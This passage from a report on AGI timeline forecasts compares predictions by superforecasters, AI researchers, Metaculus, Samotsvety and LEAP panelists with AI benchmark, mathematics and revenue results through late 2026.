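A straight line between the two nearest dates gives a rough figure for 2036. On the tasks question, the average rises from 10 percent in 2029 to 50 percent in 2060, which gives 10 + 7/31 × 40, or 19 percent, for 2036. The same method, starting from zero in 2022, gives 5 percent for the occupations question. The real curves are not straight, so these figures could be off by several points. Still, Davidson's 8 percent lies between the two, which both come from the same population of researchers.

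### Superforecasters and AI experts

Superforecasters gave the lowest forecasts for the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked in teams on long-range questions, many about catastrophes. One question was whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of advanced AI, would affirm by 2030, 2050 or 2100 that AGI exists.

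Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports the median answers. Superforecasters gave 1 percent by 2030, 21 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2100. For the same years, experts from all fields gave 3, 46 and 85 percent, and the AI specialists among them gave 9, 46 and 87 percent. Only five AI specialists answered, so the 9 percent median is one person's answer. The question also left the definition of AGI to Bostrom, who might say it had arrived before or after it met Davidson's definition.

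A second question had explicit criteria. A single system would have to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, answer questions from many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in at most 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median date was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. Superforecasters gave a 5 percent chance that this would happen before 2035. Their answers to the question about Bostrom imply a similar chance, about 7 percent by 2036.

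Each team wrote down its members' arguments. One team thought its disagreement came mainly from "projecting from very recent trends compared to taking the long view". Forecasters who looked at recent trends cited the language and image models of the previous year or two, milestones AI had reached earlier than expected, and Gato, a DeepMind system that could already do many different tasks. If the scaling hypothesis was right, AGI would need bigger models but no further theoretical breakthroughs.

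Forecasters who expected AGI to take longer replied that people had been making optimistic predictions about AI for about 75 years. Several teams recorded the view that deep learning could not reach AGI without a new breakthrough, whose timing would be very hard to predict. Others doubted that there would be enough training data, since most human behaviour had never been digitised. Teams also considered war, regulation and sabotage as possible obstacles, and one reported the suggestion that we might live in a simulation whose operators would block AGI.

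Some objections were about the test rather than the technology. One team pointed out that probably nobody would deliberately build a system with exactly the four listed skills, so the *Montezuma's Revenge* requirement might not be met until a far more capable system could learn the game as a by-product.

Individual forecasts differed widely, which the medians don't show. A few members of one team expected advanced AI within a decade, and another team's write-up included an argument for a 55 percent chance by 2030 and certainty by 2050.

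The tournament's organizers could not score the 2050 and 2100 forecasts for accuracy within a useful time, so they rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts. Superforecasters did this better than experts. But Hadshar notes in a companion post that their advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, who are a fairly small group and often discuss forecasts together. Their higher scores are therefore weak evidence that their 2050 forecasts are right.

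After the tournament the institute asked about AGI again, this time defining it as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly as that would. The median among 78 superforecasters was 13 percent by 2070. A straight line through the superforecasters' earlier answers to the Bostrom question would give over 40 percent for that year. The new definition may have seemed more demanding, and most of the 78 had not answered the Bostrom question, so it is hard to tell how much any individual's answers conflicted. Experts' figures were also much lower than before, at 25 percent for all fields and 20 percent for AI specialists. On this definition, the superforecasters gave AGI a slightly lower probability than Davidson's model, which reached 13 percent by 2060.

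### Forecasts that moved with new AI systems

The forecasting website Metaculus, which combines predictions from anyone who signs up, had two questions about AGI. The easier one required a single system to perform several tasks that a typical college graduate finds easy, such as solving the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from a picture. The system also had to explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explain its own actions. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the harder question required passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test, expertise in various fields, and the robotic skill to assemble a car from instructions. Davidson's definition doesn't require robotics, but it covers far more cognitive tasks than either question.

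The median for the easier question was about 2050 in early 2020, when only some 20 people had answered. It was 2032 in August 2020 and 2047 in October 2021. In April 2022 it dropped from 2042 to 2036 within days, and by the end of October it was 2028. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* includes a plot showing that the median for the harder question also moved later throughout 2021, the year of Davidson's report. It was mid-2057 in spring 2022 and 2039 or 2040 by October.

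In *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, Leong (2022) attributed the April drop to recent AI papers. One reader suggested that the median had risen in 2021 because no GPT-4 had appeared, then fallen because Google's new language model PaLM seemed equivalent to one. The number of forecasters on the question had also grown from 284 to 354 in a month, and another reader pointed out that newcomers with shorter timelines could have moved the median without anyone changing their mind. A third warned that AI had already almost solved the question's four tasks, and that solving them would fall well short of automating all human work.

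The forecasting team Samotsvety moved in the same direction. In September 2022, it gave a 32 percent chance of AGI within 20 years and 73 percent by 2100 (Samotsvety, 2022). Its eleven forecasters' 20-year estimates ranged from 10 to 70 percent. Many had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, but five had not been deeply involved in it before joining the team. These five gave 26 percent within 20 years and 77 percent by 2100, so the movement's influence does not explain much of the result.

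Eight forecasters answered again in January 2023, this time using the Turing test against a person who can consult experts. Samotsvety (2023) reports 31 percent by 2030, 63 percent by 2050 and a median of 2041, with individual medians from 2034 to 2060. The new definition may account for part of the change. Samotsvety's own explanation was that its members had had more time to think and had used the latest systems. Some still gave substantial weight to Laplace's rule and to semi-informative priors, the approach of Davidson's report, which pulled their estimates down. But the group as a whole now relied more on thinking through AI progress year by year, including the chance of a slowdown or a war over Taiwan. (Eli Lifland, the first author of the November 2026 forecast, contributed to this exercise.)

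### The forecasts side by side

The last column of the table below uses straight-line conversions wherever a forecaster gave no figure for 2036. Cotra appears twice, once for the 2020 model and once for the personal view she published in 2022.

| Source | Date | Method | What has to arrive | Stated forecast | By 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | 2020 | Inside-view model | Transformative AI | 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 | about 20% |
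| Davidson | March 2021 | Base rates, growth of inputs | Virtually any cognitive task at human cost | 8% by 2036, 20% by 2100 | 8% |
| Karnofsky | 2021 | Mixture | Transformative AI | over 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 | over 10% |
| Grace and colleagues, tasks | mid-2022 | Researchers' judgement | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 10% by 2029, 50% by 2060 | about 19% |
| Grace and colleagues, occupations | mid-2022 | Researchers' judgement | Every occupation automatable | 10% by 2050, 50% by 2164 | about 5% |
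| Cotra's personal view | 2022 | Judgement, informed by the model | Transformative AI | 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 | about 35% |
| Samotsvety | September 2022 | Mixture | AI that replaces human labour, or equal change | 32% by 2042, 73% by 2100 | about 22% |
| Metaculus, harder question | October 2022 | Mostly judgement | Turing test, expertise and robotics | 29% by 2030, 50% by 2039 | about 43% |
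| XPT superforecasters | October 2022 | Mixture | Bostrom affirms AGI | 1% by 2030, 21% by 2050, 75% by 2100 | about 7% |
| XPT AI specialists | October 2022 | Mixture | Bostrom affirms AGI | 9% by 2030, 46% by 2050, 87% by 2100 | about 20% |
| XPT superforecasters, later survey | Nov 2022 to Feb 2023 | Judgement | AI that replaces human labour, or equal change | 13% by 2070 | about 4% |
| Samotsvety | January 2023 | Judgement, some base rates | Turing test against an expert-assisted person | 31% by 2030, 50% by 2041 | about 41% |

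Forecasters who relied on judgements about current AI systems tended to give the highest probabilities. Epoch AI found the same pattern, with a weighted average of 25 percent by 2030 for judgement-based forecasts and 8 percent for models. But the three highest figures in the table all date from the second half of 2022 or later, after a run of impressive new systems, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the method and how much from the date. The figures available in 2021 were mostly between 10 and 20 percent, up to two and a half times Davidson's.

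The superforecasters' 7 percent gives Davidson's 8 little support, because the two forecasts happen to cross near 2036 and differ widely at other dates. Davidson's model gave a 6 percent chance of AGI by 2030 and 20 percent by 2100, while the superforecasters gave 1 percent and 75 percent. The superforecasters who answered the Bostrom question thought AGI was very unlikely this decade but very likely this century, whereas Davidson's recluse, who cannot tell how far away AGI is, must spread the probability over a much longer period.

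Differences in definition explain only some of the spread in the table. Samotsvety in September 2022 and the XPT's later survey used almost the same wording for AGI, but a straight line through Samotsvety's figures gives about 50 percent by 2070, compared with 13 percent for the XPT's superforecasters. Both groups had good forecasting records, and a few people belonged to both. Most of Samotsvety's members had at least read a long report on AI risk by Joe Carlsmith, and about five had some expertise in AI. That may have made them better informed, or it may have exposed them mainly to arguments for taking AI seriously, a selection effect that Samotsvety had considered.

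Forecasters also disagreed about whose forecasts to trust. Samotsvety's 2022 post ranked the team's forecasts above those of superforecasters, while admitting to bias, and gave little weight to Metaculus or to surveys of AI researchers. It argued that most Metaculus users had not studied the subject and that most AI researchers did not see forecasting as their job. An XPT team, by contrast, thought others had reason to defer to Metaculus because of its good record.

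The forecasts were also not independent. Karnofsky drew on Davidson and Cotra, and XPT teams cited Metaculus, the AI Impacts survey and Cotra's revised view. Hadshar records that one team copied the figures from Karnofsky's table, including Davidson's estimate of an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

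## AI capabilities from 2023 to 2026 against what was forecast

It is too early to score those AGI forecasts, since the earliest date in any of them is 2030. But forecasters also made predictions about particular AI abilities, and the dates for many of these have passed. Most predictions made more than a year ahead were too low, and those about mathematics had the largest errors.

The underestimates began before the XPT. In mid-2021, a few months after Davidson's report came out, the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional superforecasters predicted AI scores on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that progress on both tests was much faster than predicted, and that the forecasts were too low again in a follow-up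 contest for 2023. AI experts were even further off than the forecasters. In the summer of 2022, respondents to the AI Impacts survey thought AI was years away from writing a high-school history essay. ChatGPT, which could write one, came out a few months later.

### The 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had an answer. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture as well as AI. The results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from September 2025. (The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts by the Forecasting Research Institute's own count; some accounts swap the two numbers.)

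Three of the AI questions were about the best scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a reading test with questions about long passages. Another was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
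|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Better language models make all four outcomes more likely at once, so the result is closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones. It was still a bigger surprise for the superforecasters than for the experts. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'.

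The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so their low AI forecasts did not come from a general pessimism about technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts.

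The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did in both fields. This made their forecasts less accurate than the experts' on AI and more accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture, which may help explain why the two groups were almost equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public were far less accurate.

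Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming the current trend would continue. The rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change would have been a poor way to predict AI test scores. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

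The participants who did best on these questions disagreed about the long run. The institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy so far and how much risk they saw for humanity by 2100.

### One-year forecasts for 2025

Forecasters did much better when they looked only a year ahead. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress. The respondents were not a representative sample. Most had found the survey through X or the AI Digest's newsletter, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the actual results.

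| | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
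| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks nearly perfect partly because many respondents had seen a new result before they answered. While the survey was open, OpenAI reported that its new model o3 had scored 24 percent. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* separates the forecasts made before this news from the later ones. The earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025 was below 24 percent, so AI had passed that median before 2025 began. The forecasts rose a lot after the announcement.

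The respondents overestimated the result on SWE-bench Verified. Some had argued that AI companies train their models specifically to do well on it, and that scores usually rise quickly once they start to improve. Epoch AI agreed with both arguments and was slightly puzzled that the result wasn't closer to 90 percent. The respondents underestimated the result on Cybench. Many had thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

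The forecasts were furthest off on revenue, partly because the survey gave a figure for OpenAI that was already some months old. Up-to-date numbers would have put the starting point at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling from there would have given $19.2 billion, far below the $30.4 billion reached.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those with later dates and were slightly less accurate, though the difference in accuracy was not significant. More accurate benchmark forecasts need not go with earlier dates for AGI, because two people can expect the same scores and disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several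 decades away. Erdil can accept rapid progress on benchmarks because he sees them as a weaker guide to how close AGI is.

### Expert forecasts that AI overtook within months

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. It has 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists, who answer a new set of questions roughly every month. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also answer them.

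The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that 23 percent of the experts surveyed in the panel's first months predicted that AI would saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030, meaning it could solve on its own a typical problem that takes a doctoral student in mathematics several days. Among the public, 6 percent agreed. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, was more optimistic than most and expected a score of 32 percent by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. The actual score was 40 percent at the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

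LEAP's panel compares poorly with the AI Digest's survey. Half a year earlier, the survey's respondents, mostly junior enthusiasts, had predicted 40 percent for the end of 2025. Most of LEAP's forecasters gave a lower number, even though they had more recent results and a deadline one year later.

Progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, was also faster than forecast. In the LEAP survey of November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on its hardest questions to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, about five years early.

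This miss is somewhat less dramatic than it looks because, as one reader pointed out, the hard set had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. Before GPT-5.2, the top four models had solved one problem each and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two of which were new. Still, Todd gives 53 percent as the best score by the end of 2025, and luck on a few problems can't account for a gap that large.

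Todd offers two explanations for his low forecasts. The first is that AI progress had sped up in 2024 and nobody knew whether this would last. His forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new, faster one, and the faster trend continued. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. The best models have gained 14 points a year on this index since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this training gained 6 points a year.

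The other explanation is an easy arithmetic mistake. Test scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, so a rise from 2 to 4 percent represents about as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. A forecaster who sees the first rise and adds another two points for the next period will expect 6 percent, but steady progress would give about 8. The error grows with each period until the curve starts to flatten near the top.

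### Longer tasks and better predictions

Most benchmarks stop being informative once models can answer nearly everything. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure without a fixed maximum. METR records how long skilled people need for a range of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length, called the model's 50 percent time horizon, refers to human working time, and the model itself may finish much sooner.

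The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. That is nearly five doublings in 20 months, or about one every four months. METR estimates a slightly faster current pace of 3.6 months per doubling. The 27-hour figure comes from new, harder tasks with checkable answers, so it is not strictly comparable with the 2025 figure.

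LEAP's panelists made forecasts for a stricter version, in which the model must succeed 80 percent of the time. They answered in April and May 2026, and the record at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and superforecasters 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also gives the panel's median dates for an 80 percent horizon of eight hours: 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

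If the 80 percent horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would rise from three hours to eight in about five months. Todd's more modest forecast was six hours by the end of 2026, and in late October it still seemed on track. Even at six hours, the horizon would be less than one doubling short of the eight hours that the experts expected in 2030. The superforecasters were more optimistic than the experts here, unlike in the XPT.

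People have also disagreed about when AI would match human forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, the statistician Nate Silver thought AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best humans, while the economist Tyler Cowen thought it would take one or two. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, notes that people who simply extrapolated trends had long expected AI to pass the best humans in 2026 or 2027.

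So far, Cowen and the trend extrapolations have been much more accurate. Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026, he thought they were close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville 2026). He cited the Forecasting Research Institute's July announcement that AI was probably level with skilled humans on its benchmark.

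*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a similar result from a direct contest on Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI programs. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, which is far too little to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every program.

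### Mathematics in 2026

Forecasters made their worst errors about research mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and mathematicians had solved only one before 2026. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences when AI would solve an open problem of this rank. According to Todd, their median answer was about 2054.

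OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for the flow of fluids, in September 2026. The researchers' median forecast implied a wait of about 29 years, but the actual wait was 21 months.

| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | late 2024 | AI solves a Millennium problem | 1% before July 2025 | did not happen by then |
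| AI researchers | December 2024 | AI solves a problem of this rank | median about 2054 | September 2026 |
| LEAP experts | 2025 | AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium problem | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | September 2026 |
| Todd | 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem | 7% by December 2027 | September 2026 |
| Superforecasters | 2026 | Another Millennium problem solved | 10% by end of 2026 | November 2026 |

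Metaculus users answered clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* correctly, but the deadline was only months away. LEAP's experts disagreed widely about the chance of such a solution by 2040. The most optimistic quarter put it at 81 percent or more, and the least optimistic quarter at 30 percent or less. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), published that November, described such a solution as a major achievement in mathematics and noted that the panel's forecasts generally fell far short of the predictions of AI company heads.

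The superforecasters' 10 percent is perhaps the most informative forecast in the table. They gave it after AI had already solved one Millennium problem, and it covered only a few months, but it was still too low. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

In April, OpenAI used a model to find a new proof about Ramsey numbers, which describe how large a network must be before certain patterns become unavoidable, according to a timeline by Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes the next six months. In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, the first somewhat famous problem solved this way. The Navier–Stokes problem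 followed in September, and in October OpenAI released more than 700 results at once.

On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The conjecture, which dates from 1859, sets a tight limit on how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, without an ordinary paper. Independent mathematicians checked it with several proof-checking programs and confirmed it the next day.

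Computers are now also much faster at checking proofs in this way. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, used a rule of thumb that a person needs 40 hours to translate one page of an undergraduate textbook into Lean. If a page of research is 20 times as hard, a person would need 132,800 hours to translate OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper. OpenAI did it in 17 hours, but that is elapsed time on an unknown number of computers, so the saving in money may be smaller than the saving in time.

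People still did part of the work on the Riemann hypothesis. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting towards the right one, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Alessandro Maria Masullo, a mathematician working without AI, had also written a 900-page draft proof, which others are still checking. If it holds up, an unaided human reached the same goal at about the same time. The forecast of 2054 was still wrong, since Navier–Stokes had already been solved.

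In mathematics, the gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas turned out to be small. Todd had thought it might be large, and de Neufville had similarly doubted that language models could produce insights at the frontier of knowledge. Many people have held this view, and it was a good reason to expect AGI late, because if it were right, high test scores would be weak evidence of the ability to do research.

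A computer can check whether a proof is valid, but many other kinds of work give no such clear feedback. Williams thinks it possible that the intelligence needed to solve the hardest problems in abstract fields such as mathematics and coding does not extend far beyond them, so a model that can solve those problems might still struggle to plan a wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for many years, takes the opposite view. He wrote that the Riemann hypothesis was the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

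### What AI had not done by late 2026

Some predictions were too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only one had come true, that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90 percent of code. The site selects the most prominent predictions, so its failure rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Todd looked at a wider group and found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Things they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

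According to Todd, events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as *AI 2027* described, though many readers considered that scenario, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, extreme. Revenue has grown faster than in the scenario, where the largest AI company has annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026. Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

Total output and employment have changed much less. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects by now. Superforecasters had predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning at a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies reached $100 billion by July. That is still only about 0.3 percent of the size of the US economy. AI also assisted with only 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025, though this was more than the 4 percent most forecasters had expected.

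The labour market shows signs of change in entry-level technology hiring. At the 15 largest technology companies, people with at most a year of experience made up about 7 percent of new hires in late 2025, down from 15 percent in both 2019 and 2023. Some LEAP panelists attributed the drop to AI, and others to the wider economy.

The small economic effects are good evidence that AGI in Davidson's sense does not exist yet. If it did, employers would have a strong reason to replace office workers with it, and we would expect some sign of this in employment. The small effects are weaker evidence about how far away AGI is, because companies take time to reorganise their work, and a system that can do nine tenths of a job may still need a person for the rest. Employment could therefore stay almost flat until AI can do the last tenth.

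AI models still lack reliability, among other things. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of 27 hours fails half of the tasks of that length, a failure rate few employers would accept from an employee. At 80 percent success, the longest horizon in May 2026 was only three hours. Most of METR's tasks are also in software, so they provide little evidence about performance in law, management or teaching. Even in AI research, the best-covered field, the standard tests leave out much of the job. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench tasks give quick, clear feedback and rarely require doing several things at once, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code.

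## How forecasts of AGI moved from 2023 to 2026

Most forecasters who follow AI closely brought their dates for AGI forward in 2023 and 2024, pushed them back during 2025 and brought them forward again in 2026. Some now see about a 50 percent chance that AI able to do nearly all cognitive work will exist before 2028. But the median answers from LEAP's expert panel in spring 2026 imply only about a 15 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

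### Earlier dates in 2023 and 2024

In October 2023, a few months after GPT-4 came out, AI Impacts repeated its survey of AI researchers with nearly the same questions as in 2022 (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). Grace and colleagues received answers from 2,778 researchers, almost four times as many as the year before. On average, the researchers gave a 10 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047.

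The 50 percent date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 are the obvious explanation. The 50 percent date for automating every occupation moved even further, from 2164 to 2116, but the two dates were still 69 years apart.

Some of the change may come from who answered, since the 2022 survey covered authors from two conferences and the 2023 survey added four more venues. The dates also depend on the analysis. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gives only three pairs of years and probabilities. The analyst must use judgement to fit a curve to each respondent's pairs and then to combine the curves.

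Todd reports that in AI Impacts' next survey, in December 2024, the median date for AI to solve a mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. That is seven years after the date by which the 2023 respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task. The two dates don't necessarily conflict, because a machine could be better than every mathematician and still fail to solve a problem that none of them has solved. But the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem, came in November 2026, about 28 years before the survey's median date. Researchers like these can evidently place a hard intellectual milestone decades too late, which is a reason to trust their AGI dates less.

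An individual's forecasts over time are easier to interpret than surveys, because the same person answers each time. The AI Futures Project has published the past median AGI forecasts of two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
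| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The two men now define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but some of their older statements were about slightly different milestones. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported.

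Lifland started in 2021 from Karnofsky's figures, with a median of 2060, because he suspected that people drawn to AI safety were biased towards early dates. He moved to 2050 after badly underestimating progress on MATH and MMLU. He no longer remembers exactly why he reached 2038 by January 2024, but thinks the likely reasons were GPT-4 and Cotra's revised forecast. He moved to 2035 in mid-2024, at least partly because he had spent time with people who expected AGI sooner. This last revision is weak evidence for an earlier date unless those people knew something he didn't.

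Kokotajlo made his main change earlier, in December 2022, when he moved his median from 2029 to 2027 soon after joining OpenAI. He kept it there for two years. The Metaculus users' median for the harder AGI question also moved closer, from 2039 or 2040 in October 2022 to July 2031 by the start of 2025.

### Reasoning models and the retreat of 2025

By the start of 2025, OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, had persuaded many people that AGI was close, according to 80,000 Hours (2026), a careers organisation that also covers AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company knew how to build AGI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought it was probably three to five years away, and Dario Amodei expected a "country of geniuses" in a data centre within two or three years.

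AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that respondents to the AI Digest's survey, which ran at about the same time, gave a median of 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task. Lifland moved his forecast to 2032 that December because RE-Bench scores were higher than he would have guessed and an early version of his group's forecasting model gave earlier dates than he expected.

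The *AI 2027* scenario appeared in April 2025, near the peak of this optimism. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the median forecast of one author, Kokotajlo, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, and that his co-authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. It suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

Over the following months, the skills of reasoning models did not carry over to messier work as well as many people had expected. AI companies had trained these models on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and a model that had become much better at algebra still couldn't organise an event. Training models to follow instructions had carried over surprisingly well by comparison.

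Another worry was that much of the improvement could not be repeated. Reasoning models do better partly because they spend more time computing before they answer, and 80,000 Hours estimated that this extra time accounted for more than two thirds of the improvement. Increasing it from zero to a minute was practical, but increasing it from one minute to a hundred for ordinary questions would require more chips than the world has.

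The training also took a lot of computation. A model might write hundreds of pages of reasoning and receive only the feedback that its answer was wrong, with no indication of which step had failed. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that this kind of training might use computation only a millionth as efficiently as training a model to predict the next word.

Forecasters also paid more attention to an old objection. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel observed that models were becoming more impressive at the rate optimists had predicted, but more useful only at the rate pessimists had predicted. Patel and others attributed the slower growth in usefulness to models' lack of continual learning. A new employee gets much better at a job over the first few months, whereas a model stays about as good as it was on its first day.

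Kokotajlo attributed his February 2025 move to an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work, though he thought a slowdown in the returns from larger models had probably prepared him to accept it. Lifland moved his forecast to 2033 in July after correcting errors in his group's forecasting model and learning of evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. He moved it to 2035 in November because of a new version of the model. The earlier version had left out that improvements to AI get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and 80,000 Hours reports that including this added one to two years.

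A forecaster can also lower the probability of AGI by an early date without much changing it for later dates. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt thought it unlikely that AI would reliably complete month-long tasks by the start of 2028. Even if it did, he doubted that full automation of AI research would follow in time. He thought there was a reasonable case that steady growth in time horizons made automation by 2033 more likely, but that the absence of unusually fast progress outweighed it.

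The median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 over about a year, although benchmark scores in 2025 mostly matched or beat forecasts made at the start of the year. The main change was in the significance people attached to high scores.

### The reversal of 2026

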